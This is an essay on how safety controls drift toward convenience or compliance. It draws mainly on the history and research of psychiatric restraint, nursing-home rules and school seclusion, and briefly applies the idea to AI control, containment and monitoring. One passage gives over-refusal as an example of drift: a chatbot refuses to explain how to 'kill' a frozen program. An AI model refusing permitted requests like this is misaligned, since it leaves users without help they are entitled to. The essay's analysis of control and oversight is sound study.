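# How safety controls drift into tools of convenience and compliance: psychiatric restraint and AI control

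## What does it mean for a safety control to drift?

Many countries let psychiatric staff hold a patient down or lock them alone in a room to stop them from hurting someone. Suppose a man on an acute ward starts punching another patient. Three nurses hold him for a few minutes and let go once he stops. Now suppose a woman on the same ward spends the evening behind a locked door because two nurses have called in sick and nobody is free to sit with her. The staff used the same power both times, but they used it on the woman to save labour rather than to prevent an injury.

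A safety control has drifted when uses like the locked evening become routine. Psychiatry has faced this problem, and tried to correct it, for decades. Companies that build artificial intelligence now restrict and monitor their own systems in the name of safety, and those controls could drift too.

Restraint means limiting a person's movement. *Attitudes towards seclusion and restraint in mental health settings* (Kinner, Harvey and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes physical restraint by bodily force, mechanical restraint by a device, and chemical restraint by a drug given to control behaviour rather than to treat a disorder. Seclusion means confining a person alone in a room or area that they cannot leave. The researchers also asked about "emotional restraint", at the urging of advisers who had been patients. This is where patients keep their views to themselves for fear of what staff might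 do. The term has no agreed definition, but it describes how a control can produce obedience without anyone applying it.

A rule that permits restraint specifies the danger that justifies it, called the qualifying risk. For US hospitals, this is a threat to someone's immediate physical safety. When that risk is present, staff should use the least restrictive alternative, which is the mildest measure that would still prevent the harm. Using a control without the qualifying risk is convenience use if it saves effort for those who apply it, and compliance use if it punishes people or makes them obey.

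An AI control measure is any restriction on what a system may do, see or reach, or any monitoring of it, meant to prevent harm even if the system behaves badly. Containment is a control measure that confines a system to a limited environment, such as a computer with no internet connection. (Some psychiatric papers use "containment" for restraint, seclusion and forced medication together.) *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines control more narrowly, as acting before or during a system's operation. It defines oversight as setting policy or reviewing what has already happened, and counts some monitoring, such as automatic alerts about odd behaviour, as oversight. The broader definition of control suits the question of drift better because a company can repurpose a monitoring tool as easily as a hospital can repurpose a locked door. AI welfare, the question of whether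 an AI system has interests that confinement could harm, is a separate matter. Badly aimed controls can harm users and the public even if the system has no interests.

### Four kinds of drift

Drift is a lasting change in which people come to use a control more widely, for longer, or for other purposes than the risk it is meant to address warrants. A nurse who once loses her temper and locks a patient in a room has misused seclusion, but the ward has drifted only if this becomes routine. Showing drift therefore requires comparing how the control was used earlier and later.

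Drift can take four forms, and some of the clearest examples come from nursing homes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main US public health insurance programmes, sets standards for the homes those programmes pay and writes model cases for inspectors. These cases illustrate the forms misuse takes, but they don't measure how common it is.

A control's trigger can widen. Staff may briefly hold a resident still for urgent medical treatment. CMS's *Physical Restraints Critical Element Pathway* (2017), a form for inspectors, contrasts this with staff pinning the arms and legs of a confused resident who fights off care, so they can get it done. The hold may look the same, but its trigger has spread from emergency treatment to everyday care. An AI counterpart is over-refusal, where a system refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful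 one. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen program.

A control can also outlast the danger that justified it. Under the *State Operations Manual* (2000) from the Health Care Financing Administration (now CMS), emergency restraint "must not extend beyond the immediate episode". Drugs make this kind of drift easy because staff can keep giving a drug by default until someone decides to stop it. CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025) classifies a drug that a doctor started for a real symptom as a chemical restraint if staff keep giving it after the symptom has gone and it sedates the resident or makes them easier to look after.

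A control can also drift when its purpose changes but the measure stays the same. In one case that CMS lists as discipline, a resident resists a bath and pinches a staff member. Staff don't look into why he resists, and before the next bath they give him a drug to subdue him.

Finally, the measure can become the default, so that staff need a reason to leave it off. CMS describes a woman whom staff recorded on admission as at high risk of falls. They put full rails on every open side of her bed without assessing whether rails were right for her. She crawled to the foot of the bed, tried to stand and walk, fell, and needed surgery for a broken hip.

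In practice, the forms of drift overlap. Another of CMS's cases concerns a woman with dementia who arrived after a fall at home. Her doctor ordered a lap belt for whenever she was in her wheelchair, and later explained that staff had asked for it because of her falls. Nobody recorded a medical symptom that called for one. The belt stayed on from breakfast through the afternoon while she pulled at it and called for help. It had become a default with no end point, but staff still described it as fall prevention. According to CMS guidance, no evidence shows that physical restraints prevent falls.

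### When more control is not drift

An increase in restraint is not drift if the danger has increased with it. A ward that starts taking patients from a secure unit that has shut down may have more assaults, so staff may restrain patients more often. If they still do so only in response to an assault, and stop when the assault ends, restraint has increased in line with the risk. The same is true when a developer cuts off a model's internet access after finding that the new version can break into other computers.

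The people who report the risk are often the same people whose work the control reduces. Restraint can also cause the behaviour that seems to justify it. CMS lists confusion and agitation among the possible complications of restraint. Staff on a ward could restrain patients, watch them grow agitated, and sincerely conclude that their patients are more dangerous than before.

For psychotropic drugs, which act on the mind and behaviour, CMS has a practical test called gradual dose reduction. Unless there is a clinical reason not to, the home lowers the dose step by step and watches whether the symptoms come back. Their return is evidence that the resident still needs the drug, but if they stay away, the home has been sedating someone for no medical reason. The test works well for symptoms that are frequent and easy to see. Some of the harms that AI developers worry about, however, might occur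 only once in ten years, and a month without incident after loosening a control proves very little about a danger that rare.

Other controls were meant for both safety and compliance from the start. In 2014, Kinner and colleagues surveyed 1,150 Australian patients, carers and mental health professionals. The benefits respondents most often saw in seclusion and restraint were the patient's safety, the safety of staff and others, and "setting behavioural boundaries". Professionals were the most likely to see benefits. The respondents were volunteers recruited online, so we can't tell from the survey how common these views are among staff in general. Still, a nurse who believes that setting limits is a proper use of seclusion is not departing from an earlier purpose when she uses it that way. If her hospital has always agreed with her, it may be using seclusion to enforce compliance, and that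 may be objectionable, but it has not drifted. Critics can appeal to the original rule when a control has drifted, but if it openly had both purposes, they have to argue about the rule itself. We would need historical evidence to tell whether psychiatric restraint ever had a single purpose to drift from.

### Intent and effect

US nursing-home regulations give residents the right to be free from restraints "imposed for purposes of discipline or convenience" and not needed to treat a medical symptom. In hospitals, the qualifying ground is immediate danger instead. CMS defines discipline as any action a home takes to punish or penalise residents. This definition depends on the home's motive and has hardly changed since 2000.

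CMS has, however, changed its definition of convenience. In 2000 HCFA defined it as any action taken "to control a resident's behavior or manage a resident's behavior" with less effort and not in the resident's best interest. CMS's *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM)* (2016) repeated that sentence. To apply it, an inspector had to judge what the staff were trying to do. CMS now defines convenience by the action's effect. For physical restraints, it is the result of any action that changes a resident's behaviour so that the resident needs less effort or care, where this is not in the resident's best interest. For drugs, CMS adds that the change may come about "intentionally or unintentionally".

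The new definition most likely took effect on 28 November 2017. CMS's *Revision to State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix PP* (2017), issued in March of that year, added new regulations but kept the older guidance. The wording had begun to change by May, when CMS's inspection form had inspectors check whether a restraint "results in convenience for staff". CMS's *Revision to State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix PP for Phase 2* (2017), a memo of 30 June, announced rewritten guidance for 28 November, and the list of revisions in *Appendix PP State Operations Manual* gives the guidance's issue date as 22 November. However, CMS's *Revisions to State Operation Manual (SOM), Appendix PP Guidance to Surveyors* (2022) changed the restraint passages again, so the definition could in principle date from then.

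The effect of this change is easiest to see in the case of a resident who could walk but had fallen in the past when trying to stand. Every afternoon, while staff looked after other people, they put him in a bean bag chair that he could not get out of. They did not think of the chair as a restraint, so they never assessed whether he had a symptom that called for one. He told the inspector that he felt humiliated, especially because he enjoyed talking with the other residents.

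The staff could honestly say they did it because they were afraid he would fall. That is a decent defence under the older definition. An inspector might still have found against the home, but only by arguing that fear of a fall was not the real motive, or not the only one. Under the newer definition, the inspector needs to show only that the man could not rise, that no one had identified a medical symptom, and that the arrangement left staff free for other work, all of which anyone can check. CMS grades the case as actual harm.

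An intent test catches some cases. In Human Rights Watch's *Why Are Nursing Homes Drugging Dementia Patients Without Their Consent* (2018), a researcher reports that staff "frankly admitted" giving residents antipsychotic drugs for their own convenience. But the test depends on candour, so it will mostly catch staff who admit their intent. CMS seems to have recognised this problem with interviews in general. It tells inspectors to describe the device and avoid the word "restraint", because the interviewee may not recognise it as one, and to ask staff how the device has changed the way they care for the resident.

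An effect test could catch too much, because any treatment that relieves a person's distress will probably make that person easier to look after. CMS deals with this by keeping a second condition, that the drug or device must also be unnecessary or against the resident's interest. In practice, this moves the burden of proof to the home, which has to show a need, while the inspector no longer has to show a motive. The move is incomplete because the regulation still refers to "purposes" and only the guidance refers to effects, which leaves a home some room to contest a finding.

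Monitoring can also count as restraint when judged by its effects. In 2000, and again in 2016, the agency's list of alternatives to restraint included fitting a resident with a device that monitors attempts to get up. By May 2017, seeing such an alarm was enough reason for an inspector to open the restraint form. CMS explains that a resident may be afraid to move in case the alarm goes off, and that the alarm may then act as a physical restraint. A home that had swapped belts for alarms could have reported fewer restraints even though its residents moved no more than before. This is substitution, which means replacing a restriction that is counted or banned with one that is not.

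### Function creep and the normalisation of deviance

Two older ideas describe parts of this drift. Function creep is the gradual spread of a system beyond the purpose for which people accepted it. The US government created the Social Security number in the 1930s to track workers' earnings, and tax offices, banks and the armed forces later adopted it as a general identity number. Of the four kinds of drift, function creep corresponds to the change of purpose. It is less useful for describing a restraint that keeps its official purpose but goes on too long.

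The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance in her study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came home safely, they found it easier to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, until a seal failed and seven people died. A group can drift from its own standard in this way while each step looks reasonable to those taking it, and a ward can come to lock its doors routinely by the same process. But the shuttle engineers drifted towards too little caution, whereas restraint usually drifts towards too much control. Both can happen on the same ward, which may keep a quiet patient locked in out of habit while skipping the checks on a patient in real danger.

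## Was psychiatric restraint ever only an emergency measure?

For the most part, psychiatric restraint was standard practice first and limited to emergencies later. Asylums restrained people routinely for centuries, and the US government had no emergency-only rule for psychiatric hospitals until 1999.

### From chains to locked rooms

*Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* (Whittington, Aluh and Caldas-de-Almeida, 2023) reports that families in ancient Greece and Rome often locked mentally ill relatives up at home, and that chains were common. In the Middle Ages, monasteries, churches and civil authorities kept the most serious cases in cells. There were exceptions, such as Geel in Belgium, where farmers took mentally ill people into their homes. *Hamilton Labbat on the Use and Abuse of Restraint*, a nineteenth-century article, recalls a patient named Norris at the old Bethlem hospital in London,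 who wore an iron collar and lay on straw in a trough, fixed to the wall by a double chain. A chain like that stays on whether or not the person is violent, so it is not a response to an emergency.

Late in the eighteenth century, several reformers began removing patients' chains. The French physician Philippe Pinel is traditionally said to have freed the patients at the Bicêtre asylum in Paris in 1793. In England, William Tuke founded the York Retreat, which kept mechanical restraint to a minimum. But Pinel still relied on straitjackets, cold showers and intimidation to keep his wards calm (Klein, *A Theory of Punishment*, 2011), which is a much broader aim than preventing injury.

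The non-restraint movement went further and tried to abolish mechanical restraint. It began at the small Lincoln asylum, where the house surgeon, Robert Gardiner Hill, announced in 1838 that he had managed without restraint devices for 16 months. John Conolly brought the system to the much larger Hanwell asylum, west of London, when he became its resident physician in 1839.

Conolly's observations on the wards are some of the best early evidence of why staff used restraint. *On the Treatment of the Insane* (Conolly and Tulk, 1842) describes a young woman, once a music teacher, whom Conolly saw on his first visit. Straps held her to the bed by the neck, waist and feet, and hard leather cases enclosed her hands. She was too weak to sit up. Staff had kept her like this for weeks, and the only reasons they gave were that she was troublesome, undressed herself and was always in mischief.

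The matron later listed 41 patients, almost all of whom had been in constant restraint. Conolly freed all of them before the end of September 1839, and two years later staff had not put any of them back in restraints. Conolly had an interest in showing that his policy worked, and he could still lock a violent patient in a room. Even so, it is hard to believe that constant restraint had been an emergency measure for these patients if they could go without it for two years.

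Conolly also explained how patients ended up this way. Restless patients needed almost constant watching, and attendants could avoid this work by putting a patient's hands in a leather muff or locking their ankles together. Many such patients came "by degrees" to spend most or all of their time in restraint. He concluded that abuse was certain to creep in wherever coercion was allowed. His account describes drift but is weak evidence for it, because he arrived at the end of the process and the attendants had kept no records of whom they restrained.

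Giving up restraint also cost money. Suzuki (1995) argues in *The Politics and Ideology of Non-Restraint* that ending restraint at Hanwell was as much the project of the county magistrates who ran the asylum as it was Conolly's. The magistrates were competing with a central government that had begun to inspect local prisons, and they wanted a spectacular success. They agreed to raise the weekly payment for each patient by 60 per cent, and they set out the attendants' duties in minute detail, with fines for neglect.

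The attendants still had to manage violent patients, and Conolly had them lock such patients in a bedroom. Under his rules, staff could not use seclusion as a punishment, had to report every case promptly, and had to try ending it after half an hour to two hours. But he predicted that the attendants fondest of restraint would abuse seclusion until it became just as objectionable.

Asylums that gave up mechanical restraint commonly used more seclusion, as Topp (2018) found in *Single Rooms, Seclusion and the Non-Restraint Movement in British Asylums, 1838–1844*. In 1843 the Metropolitan Commissioners in Lunacy, who inspected asylums across England, watched four or five nurses at Hanwell force a struggling woman into a cell. In their report the next year, they wrote that solitary confinement was "coming into more general use" and warned that it was harder to detect than straps. In 1845 Parliament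 made asylums keep a register of seclusion as well as restraint.

Much the same happened at Lincoln. Hill's successor, William Smith, wrote in 1841 that attendants had "become accustomed to rely upon seclusion, instead of increased attention, in troublesome cases". Lincoln then abolished seclusion too, but in 1844 the Commissioners knew of no other asylum that had done so.

Seclusion was a substitute for straps, and it is also the clearest case in this early history of a control coming into wider use. Within about six years, a supporter of non-restraint, its opponents and outside inspectors all described staff relying on it. Topp draws on letters, pamphlets and official reports rather than counts, so we can't say how large the increase was. Some of the loudest complaints also came from doctors who wanted to bring the straps back.

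### Why American doctors kept restraint

American asylum superintendents knew about the British experiment, and most declined to follow it. Psychiatric News' *The Question of Restraint* describes their debates. Luther Bell, who ran the McLean asylum in Massachusetts, told his colleagues in 1855 that he had visited Hanwell and found "strong rooms" and extra attendants in place of the straitjackets. The superintendents thought doctors should restrain patients as little as possible and never as a punishment, but they saw no way to avoid it with some patients who were suicidal, manic, self-mutilating or dangerous to others.

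They also thought of restraint as medicine. At their meeting in 1874, a Dr Hughes of St Louis called it a medical question, to be decided for each patient with the aim of curing them. Their association had described mechanical restraint as a "moral instrument", according to Klein. One popular device was the crib bed, a low lattice-work cage. Patients inside it wore no restraints, so a doctor could keep someone in one all night and truthfully report that he had not tied them down.

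In 1875 John Charles Bucknill, an English asylum doctor, offered £100 to any American superintendent who could find restraint of any form in British asylums during a month's tour, but nobody took up the offer. In her chapter *The great restraint controversy* (2018, first published in 1988), the historian Nancy Tomes traces the quarrel over restraint partly to professional rivalries and to differences between the two countries' asylum systems. As Suzuki summarises her argument, British public asylum doctors were competing with lay reformers and private madhouse owners, and non-restraint raised their standing. American doctors faced less of this competition and so had less to gain from non-restraint.

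Not every American asylum relied on restraint. The Pennsylvania Hospital for the Insane used restraining devices in only two cases in a year, according to the *Report of the Pennsylvania Hospital for the Insane, for the Year 1842*. But even there, the accepted reason for restraint was the "benefit or safety of the patient", which covers more than emergencies. American doctors rejected punishment early on, but they did not reject restraint as treatment.

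### *Youngberg v. Romeo*

A century later, American law still left the decision largely to professionals. In *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered for the first time which constitutional rights people with intellectual disabilities keep after a state commits them to an institution.

Nicholas Romeo was 33 and could not speak. After his father died in 1974, his mother could not control his violence, and a court committed him to Pennhurst, a Pennsylvania state institution. She sued in 1976, alleging that he had been injured there at least 63 times. Some of his injuries came from his own violence and some from other residents. Staff later moved him to Pennhurst's hospital ward with a broken arm. A doctor there had him restrained for part of each day, generally with soft restraints on his arms, to protect him and other patients, some of whom were in traction or on drips.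 After his arm healed, he stayed on the ward because both sides had agreed that he should remain there while the lawsuit was pending. His side then added a claim that staff were routinely restraining him for long periods.

The appeals court had held that restraint looks like punishment unless the state can show a "compelling necessity" for it. The Supreme Court rejected that test because it would put too great a burden on institutions and on professional judgment. It ruled that a state may restrain residents to the extent that professionals judge it necessary for safety or for needed training. Judges must presume that a qualified professional's decision is valid, and can impose liability only if the decision departs so far from accepted practice that it cannot really have been based on professional judgment.

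The Court did recognise Romeo's rights to reasonable safety, to freedom from unreasonable restraint, and to enough training to protect both. *Restraint and Seclusion in Psychiatric Treatment Settings* (Recupero, Price and colleagues, 2011) lists the decision among those that set patients' minimum constitutional rights.

Psychiatrists could also read the decision as permission to restrain patients before danger was immediate. *Seclusion and Restraint in 1985*, a review of research on adult psychiatric wards, interpreted it as suggesting that staff might restrain patients for disruptive behaviour that could lead to violence. The justices never mention disruptive behaviour, but this is an easy inference from their standard, which required a judgment that restraint was necessary for safety but did not require the danger to be immediate. A psychiatrist who believes that shouting tends to lead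 to violence could order seclusion for a shouting patient, and a court would start by presuming that the psychiatrist was right.

The Court defended this deference partly on the ground that such institutions are often "overcrowded and understaffed". That is a fair reason not to threaten a busy nurse with a lawsuit over every decision. But restraint also saves the most labour on a short-staffed ward, so judges would defer to staff where staff were most tempted to use it for convenience.

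The 1985 review of 13 studies found that staff used seclusion and restraint more often to contain behaviour that might lead to violence than to control violence itself. Practice varied widely with the kind of patients a hospital took and the philosophy of its staff. The review reported "overwhelming empirical support" for stepping in before disruption became violence, provided that the decision rested on sound clinical judgment, and it did not treat such early use as an abuse.

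Some of this early use may have been justified. Even a strict emergency rule would let staff hold a man who has raised a chair over someone's head, because he is an immediate danger even though he has not yet hit anyone. The review's broad category could include him along with a man who paces and swears but may never hit anyone. Staff also cannot know afterwards whether a patient they secluded early would have become violent, so they may take a calm ward as proof that they were right even when they were wrong.

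### The deaths that led to a federal rule

In March 1998 an 11-year-old boy, Andrew McClain, died in a Connecticut psychiatric hospital. His death prompted the state's *Hartford Courant* newspaper to investigate restraint across the country. In October it published Weiss's *Deadly restraint* (1998), a five-part series that reported 142 deaths since 1988 during or shortly after restraint or seclusion. The deaths occurred in psychiatric hospitals and wards, institutions for people with intellectual disabilities, group homes and residential centres.

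No agency kept a national list of these deaths, so the reporters compiled one. Over five months they contacted licensing agencies, child fatality review boards and patient advocates in all 50 states, and searched federal databases and news archives. Their count depended heavily on who had kept records. New York was the only state that required every such death to be reported to an independent agency and investigated, and it had found 64 between 1988 and 1997. The reporters could confirm only 12 in California over the same period, because the state did not collect the data.

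The newspaper also hired a statistician, Roberta Glass, to estimate the true number of deaths. She calculated that there would be about 50 a year if the whole country used restraint as often as New York did. Because surveys had found higher rates of restraint elsewhere, she put the upper end at 150. She called these figures "only rough approximations". Weiss's *National Restraint Death Database* (1998) cautions that a death after restraint does not necessarily mean the institution gave poor care.

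Ten members of Congress then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, to look into the problem. GAO's *Improper Restraint or Seclusion Use Places People at Risk* (1999) identified 24 deaths in fiscal year 1998 by surveying the agencies that protect patients' rights in each state and the District of Columbia. Only 15 of the 51 agencies received systematic reports of deaths, so GAO thought the real number was probably much higher.

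In July 1999 HCFA (now CMS) issued the rule that restricts restraint and seclusion in hospitals. Recupero and colleagues credit the *Courant* with prompting the wave of regulation. The federal government already regulated restraint in nursing homes and in some institutions for people with intellectual disabilities, but GAO found that it had no such rule for psychiatric hospitals before July 1999. Some states had their own rules, though these often did not cover private facilities.

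### Is "drift" the right word?

There is little sign that hospitals in general ever restrained people only in emergencies. Reformers and regulators imposed that standard on wards that had long used restraint to keep order, save work and treat patients. Many staff who still used restraint for these purposes after 1999 were continuing a practice that predated the rule.

In the 1990s, some clinicians still saw seclusion as more than an emergency measure. They recommended it as an early step to reduce overstimulation, teach self-control and protect the treatment setting. Conolly had similarly defended it in 1841 as a way to shield an "irritable brain" from further irritation. GAO found general agreement that staff may restrain or seclude someone who is about to cause physical harm, but far less agreement about any other use. The National Association of State Mental Health Program Directors' *Position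 Statement on Seclusion and Restraint* classes both measures as last resorts for safety, not as treatment.

Asylum doctors did profess some limits, so practice could drift into punishment. American superintendents condemned punishment in the 1850s and Conolly forbade it in his seclusion rules, so a ward that came to punish patients had departed from its profession's own standard. Drift is a less convincing description of keeping order or calming patients, because many doctors openly regarded those as proper uses.

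The evidence that the use of a control really widened comes mainly from the 1840s, when seclusion spread as mechanical restraint declined. Conolly's story of patients slipping by degrees into permanent restraint also suggests widening, but it is much weaker evidence. The 1985 review combined studies of staff practice but did not track whether staff used these controls more than before. It therefore shows only a gap between practice and a strict emergency standard, which federal law did not yet impose on psychiatric hospitals.

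The death counts can't show a trend either. The *Courant* counted 142 deaths, roughly 14 a year, and GAO found 24 in a single year, but the two used different methods and both missed unreported deaths.

The 1999 rule made drift easier to identify in US hospitals because it gave them a common standard. A ward that followed the rule for five years and then began locking patients in when it was short of staff would have drifted in the full sense. A ward that had never stopped locking patients in for that reason would be breaking the same rule, but its managers would have to teach staff a new way of working because they had no earlier one to restore.

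## How often is restraint used without a safety reason?

Where laws reserve restraint for emergencies, researchers can count the uses that break the rule, but their counts vary widely. Vruwink, VanDerNagel and colleagues (2022), in *“Disruptive Behavior” or “Expected Benefit” Are Rationales of Seclusion Without Prior Aggression*, report that in earlier studies about half of all seclusions followed aggression or an imminent threat of it. The figures in individual studies ranged from 12 to 100 per cent.

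Researchers count aggression because staff tend to record it, but it is only a rough measure of the immediate danger that would justify restraint or seclusion. Aggression such as swearing at a nurse may not put anyone in immediate danger. A confused patient who tries to leave the ward and cross a busy road is in danger even if they threaten no one. Seclusion without prior aggression therefore deserves a closer look, but it may not be misuse.

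### Why the studies disagree

Researchers define restraint differently. *Variations in definitions used for describing restrictive care practices (seclusion and restraint)* compares the definitions in studies of adult wards. One Italian study counted holding a patient's limb by hand as physical restraint only if it lasted more than 15 minutes, so its figures exclude shorter holds. An American study counted physical holds along with mitts and cuffs.

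The definition of aggression can matter just as much, because a broader one can double the share of episodes counted as following aggression. Keski-Valkama (2010), in *The Use of Seclusion and Mechanical Restraint in Psychiatry*, analysed a survey of every psychiatric hospital in Finland, covering one week in each of five years between 1990 and 2004. Staff gave reasons for 668 episodes. The most common reason, at 47 per cent, was agitation or disorientation with no sign of actual or threatened violence. Actual violence, including suicidal behaviour, accounted for 22 per cent. Adding threats of violence raises that to 32 per cent, and adding damage to property and unspecified "aggression/dangerousness" raises it to 44 per cent.

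More than half of the Finnish episodes were not prompted by aggression, even on the broadest definition. Some of these may still have been lawful. Finland revised its Mental Health Act in 2002 to specify when staff could use these measures, but the Act also let them isolate a patient for undefined "other particular reasons".

Another Finnish study, a 2003 paper by Kaltiala-Heino and colleagues that Vruwink and colleagues summarise, also found that the most common reasons were agitation and disorientation without actual or threatened violence. Keski-Valkama lists it among several papers in which such reasons accounted for between 21 and 44 per cent of episodes. *Coercion and restrictions in psychiatric inpatient treatment*, an earlier study by the same group (Kaltiala-Heino, Korkeila and colleagues, 2000), examined the use of coercion through the hospital records of 1,543 admissions in three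 university towns rather than through surveys of staff.

The national survey was repeated in the same form, so it can also show drift. Agitation was the reason for 43 per cent of episodes in 1990 and 44 per cent in 2004, and a patient's risk of seclusion also changed little. But the median seclusion grew from 5.6 hours to 17.1. It looks as if patients were being kept in seclusion after the danger that justified it had passed. However, Finland was closing psychiatric beds in these years, and the patients still in hospital may have been more acutely ill, which could also explain the longer seclusions.

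The reasons staff give for seclusion and restraint also differ between hospitals. Betemps and colleagues compared US veterans' hospitals in 1993. Vruwink and colleagues report that, in this study, staff at the hospitals with the highest rates of seclusion and restraint cited agitation more often than staff elsewhere, while staff at hospitals with lower rates more often cited disruptive behaviour. A patient who paces and shouts could fit either description, so which one a nurse writes down may depend partly on local habit.

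*Length of Time Spent in Seclusion and Restraint by Patients* covers 82 veterans' medical centres. In the 20 it classed as heavier users of seclusion and restraint, patients spent two to three times longer in these measures per incident than patients elsewhere. The comparison is partly circular, because the paper classed the centres by how long patients spent in these measures. The heavier users may also have had more difficult patients.

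Differences between patients probably cannot explain all of the variation, though. Keski-Valkama describes a 1990 study by Way and Banks of 23 hospitals with the same policies. Staff secluded or restrained between 0.4 and 9.4 per cent of patients, depending on the hospital, and the patients' characteristics did not fully account for the gap. The kind of hospital matters too. *De-escalation techniques used, and reasons for seclusion and restraint* (Tiihonen, Repo-Tiihonen and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 144 episodes at a Finnish forensic hospital, most of which followed threats or violence.

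### One Dutch hospital, counted two ways

In Vruwink and colleagues' own study, the answer depended heavily on which records the researchers read. Of the 1,106 patients who entered a Dutch mental health trust in 2008 and 2009, staff secluded 184 at least once, and the researchers examined each patient's first seclusion. They defined aggression broadly, as any behaviour that threatened or harmed the patient, other people or property, but did not count agitation alone.

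The researchers first checked the incident forms that staff fill in when they witness aggression, and the reports that Dutch law requires hospitals to send to the national inspectorate, giving reasons for coercive measures. These forms showed aggression in 78 of the 184 cases. Two of the researchers then read nurses' and doctors' daily notes on the other 106 patients. They found aggression in 62 more cases and none in 23. The records for the remaining 21 cases held too little information to classify the seclusion.

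| Records and patients counted | Seclusions without recorded aggression | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Forms only, 163 classifiable patients | 85 | 52% |
| Forms and patient files, 163 classifiable patients | 23 | 14% |
| Forms and patient files, all 184 patients, if none of the 21 unclassified cases involved aggression | 44 | 24% |

Based on both the forms and the notes, one in seven of these seclusions had nothing to do with aggression. The forms alone would have put the figure at half. Most earlier studies used staff questionnaires or specific forms, so some of their high figures may come from missing paperwork.

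The lower figure is also biased. A single mention of aggression in any source put a patient in the aggressive group, whatever the other sources recorded. The incident forms also could not show whether the aggression came before or after the seclusion. If a patient was calm until nurses took hold of him and then hit one of them, the study would have counted him as aggressive beforehand.

The unclassified cases add more doubt because they are almost as numerous as the seclusions without aggression. They more often involved patients on long-stay wards. The researchers suggest that staff may write fewer notes about patients they know well, perhaps especially when there was no aggression to report. The hospital also began a programme in 2006 to reduce seclusion, which may have removed some of the less justified uses before the study started.

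The 23 patients' notes gave two main reasons for seclusion, and both applied to at least five patients. Thirteen patients had been disruptive. One woman screamed in the early morning and woke other patients, and the nurses could not calm her. In 15 cases, staff or the patient expected seclusion to help the patient, usually by giving them rest and quiet.

Some of these cases look much worse than others. Nurses gave one man, who had been pushing and racially abusing other patients, a choice between an hour in his room and a whole night in seclusion. When he did not keep to the hour, they forced him into seclusion. This is close to using seclusion to enforce compliance, since he faced the longer confinement for disobeying. His inclusion in the non-aggressive group is also odd, because pushing people seems to meet the researchers' definition of aggression.

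At the other extreme, an anxious man who believed strangers had threatened him with a knife asked to go to the seclusion room at 2:30 a.m. Dutch hospitals record seclusion whether or not the patient agrees to it, so the study counted him. Staff put another patient, who was heavily sedated and at risk of falling, in a seclusion room with the doors open, where nurses could see her better. This may have saved staff work, but the risk of a fall was real, and it is doubtful that she was secluded at all with the doors open.

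The 14 per cent is not a rate of misuse, because it includes people who asked for seclusion and leaves out anyone who made a threat in the morning but was secluded that evening for another reason.

Sixteen of the 23 seclusions without aggression (70 per cent) began between 7 pm and 7 am, compared with 46 per cent of those that followed aggression. Fewer staff are available at night, and a noisy patient can wake the others. The researchers warn that the difference could be due to chance, because they tested many factors and the numbers are small.

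The Dutch researchers also found that seclusions on a patient's first day usually followed aggression. In Finland, staff gave actual violence as the reason for only 11 per cent of episodes in the first few days of a stay, and agitation for 66 per cent. Differences in definition may explain some of this gap, because the Dutch researchers counted any threat they could find in the notes, while the Finnish survey assigned each episode a single reason.

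### Records that staff write about themselves

In all of these studies, the evidence about why staff used a control comes mostly from the staff. Vruwink and colleagues suspect that hospitals exaggerate somewhat when they account for a seclusion to the inspectorate. They also think that some nurses may hesitate to write down a reason when there was no aggression, and that busy nurses may leave incidents out. Exaggeration makes seclusion look more justified than it was, but missing notes can make a justified seclusion look arbitrary, and nobody knows which error is larger.

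Researchers can partly check the reasons on file against patients' accounts. Keski-Valkama interviewed 106 Finnish patients after seclusion, and in 24 per cent of cases the reason the patient gave differed from the one on file. Two-thirds saw their seclusion as a punishment, although 93 per cent thought that psychiatric hospitals need seclusion. Keski-Valkama did not interview the most disturbed patients, who could not give informed consent. A patient's memory of a crisis is not necessarily more reliable than a nurse's note, but with this much disagreement, researchers should not rely on the file alone.

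The length of an episode is another clue, and it does not depend on the reason staff wrote down. In the Finnish survey, the median episode lasted 240 minutes when a patient had attacked another patient and 592 minutes when a patient had attacked a member of staff. If staff held people only until the danger passed, it is hard to see why episodes after attacks on staff should last more than twice as long. The attacks on staff may have been more serious, but Keski-Valkama raises the possibility that staff were unknowingly punishing patients. A count of episodes that began without a safety reason would miss this, because all of these episodes began with violence.

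Published hospital statistics do not show how often restraint is used without a safety reason. US hospitals report their rates of seclusion and restraint to CMS, and Vincent Staggs compared the figures for 1,642 facilities. Psychiatric News (2020) reports that the data contain errors and lack detail about patients. *Variability in Psychiatric Facility Seclusion and Restraint Rates* adds that no regulator or professional body seems to have defined an acceptable rate, so a high rate does not prove misuse.

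### Locked rooms in Illinois schools

In Illinois, outsiders checked staff's written reasons on a much larger scale, though in schools rather than hospitals. State law allowed schools to physically restrain a pupil or shut them in a room ("isolated timeout") only when the pupil posed a threat to their own safety or someone else's. This is close to the risk that justifies restraint in a hospital. Schools had to write a detailed report on every incident, but the state did not collect the reports.

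*The Quiet Rooms* (2019), a joint investigation by ProPublica and the *Chicago Tribune*, drew on records requested under public records law. The two newsrooms sent requests to the 133 Illinois districts that had told the federal government they used seclusion in 2015–16, and to every special-education district and cooperative in the state. Nearly 200 districts responded, and more than 100 provided records. Nine refused to provide any.

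The reporters examined nearly 50,000 pages over most of a year. They sorted the reasons staff had given into categories such as physical aggression, disruption and disrespect. If a report mentioned a child "kicking staff", they coded it as physical aggression. They also noted whether staff had documented a safety threat and whether it arose before or after the timeout began. The timing matters because a child may start kicking only after an adult has shut the door. The Dutch researchers could not always make this distinction.

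A larger team then checked 14 items in each of 631 records from 53 districts. They disagreed with a small percentage of the entries and found no widespread problems. Their check shows that the reporters copied and sorted the reports consistently, but it cannot show whether the reports were true.

The database held about 20,000 seclusions from 83 districts over 15 months. About 12,000 of the reports gave enough detail to show what prompted the seclusion, according to a passage quoted in *Please, please, please open the door* (Miller, 2019). In more than a third of those, staff documented no safety reason. The reporters also logged about 15,000 physical restraints, using the same ProPublica coding method, and Boing Boing (2019) reports that about a quarter had no documented safety reason.

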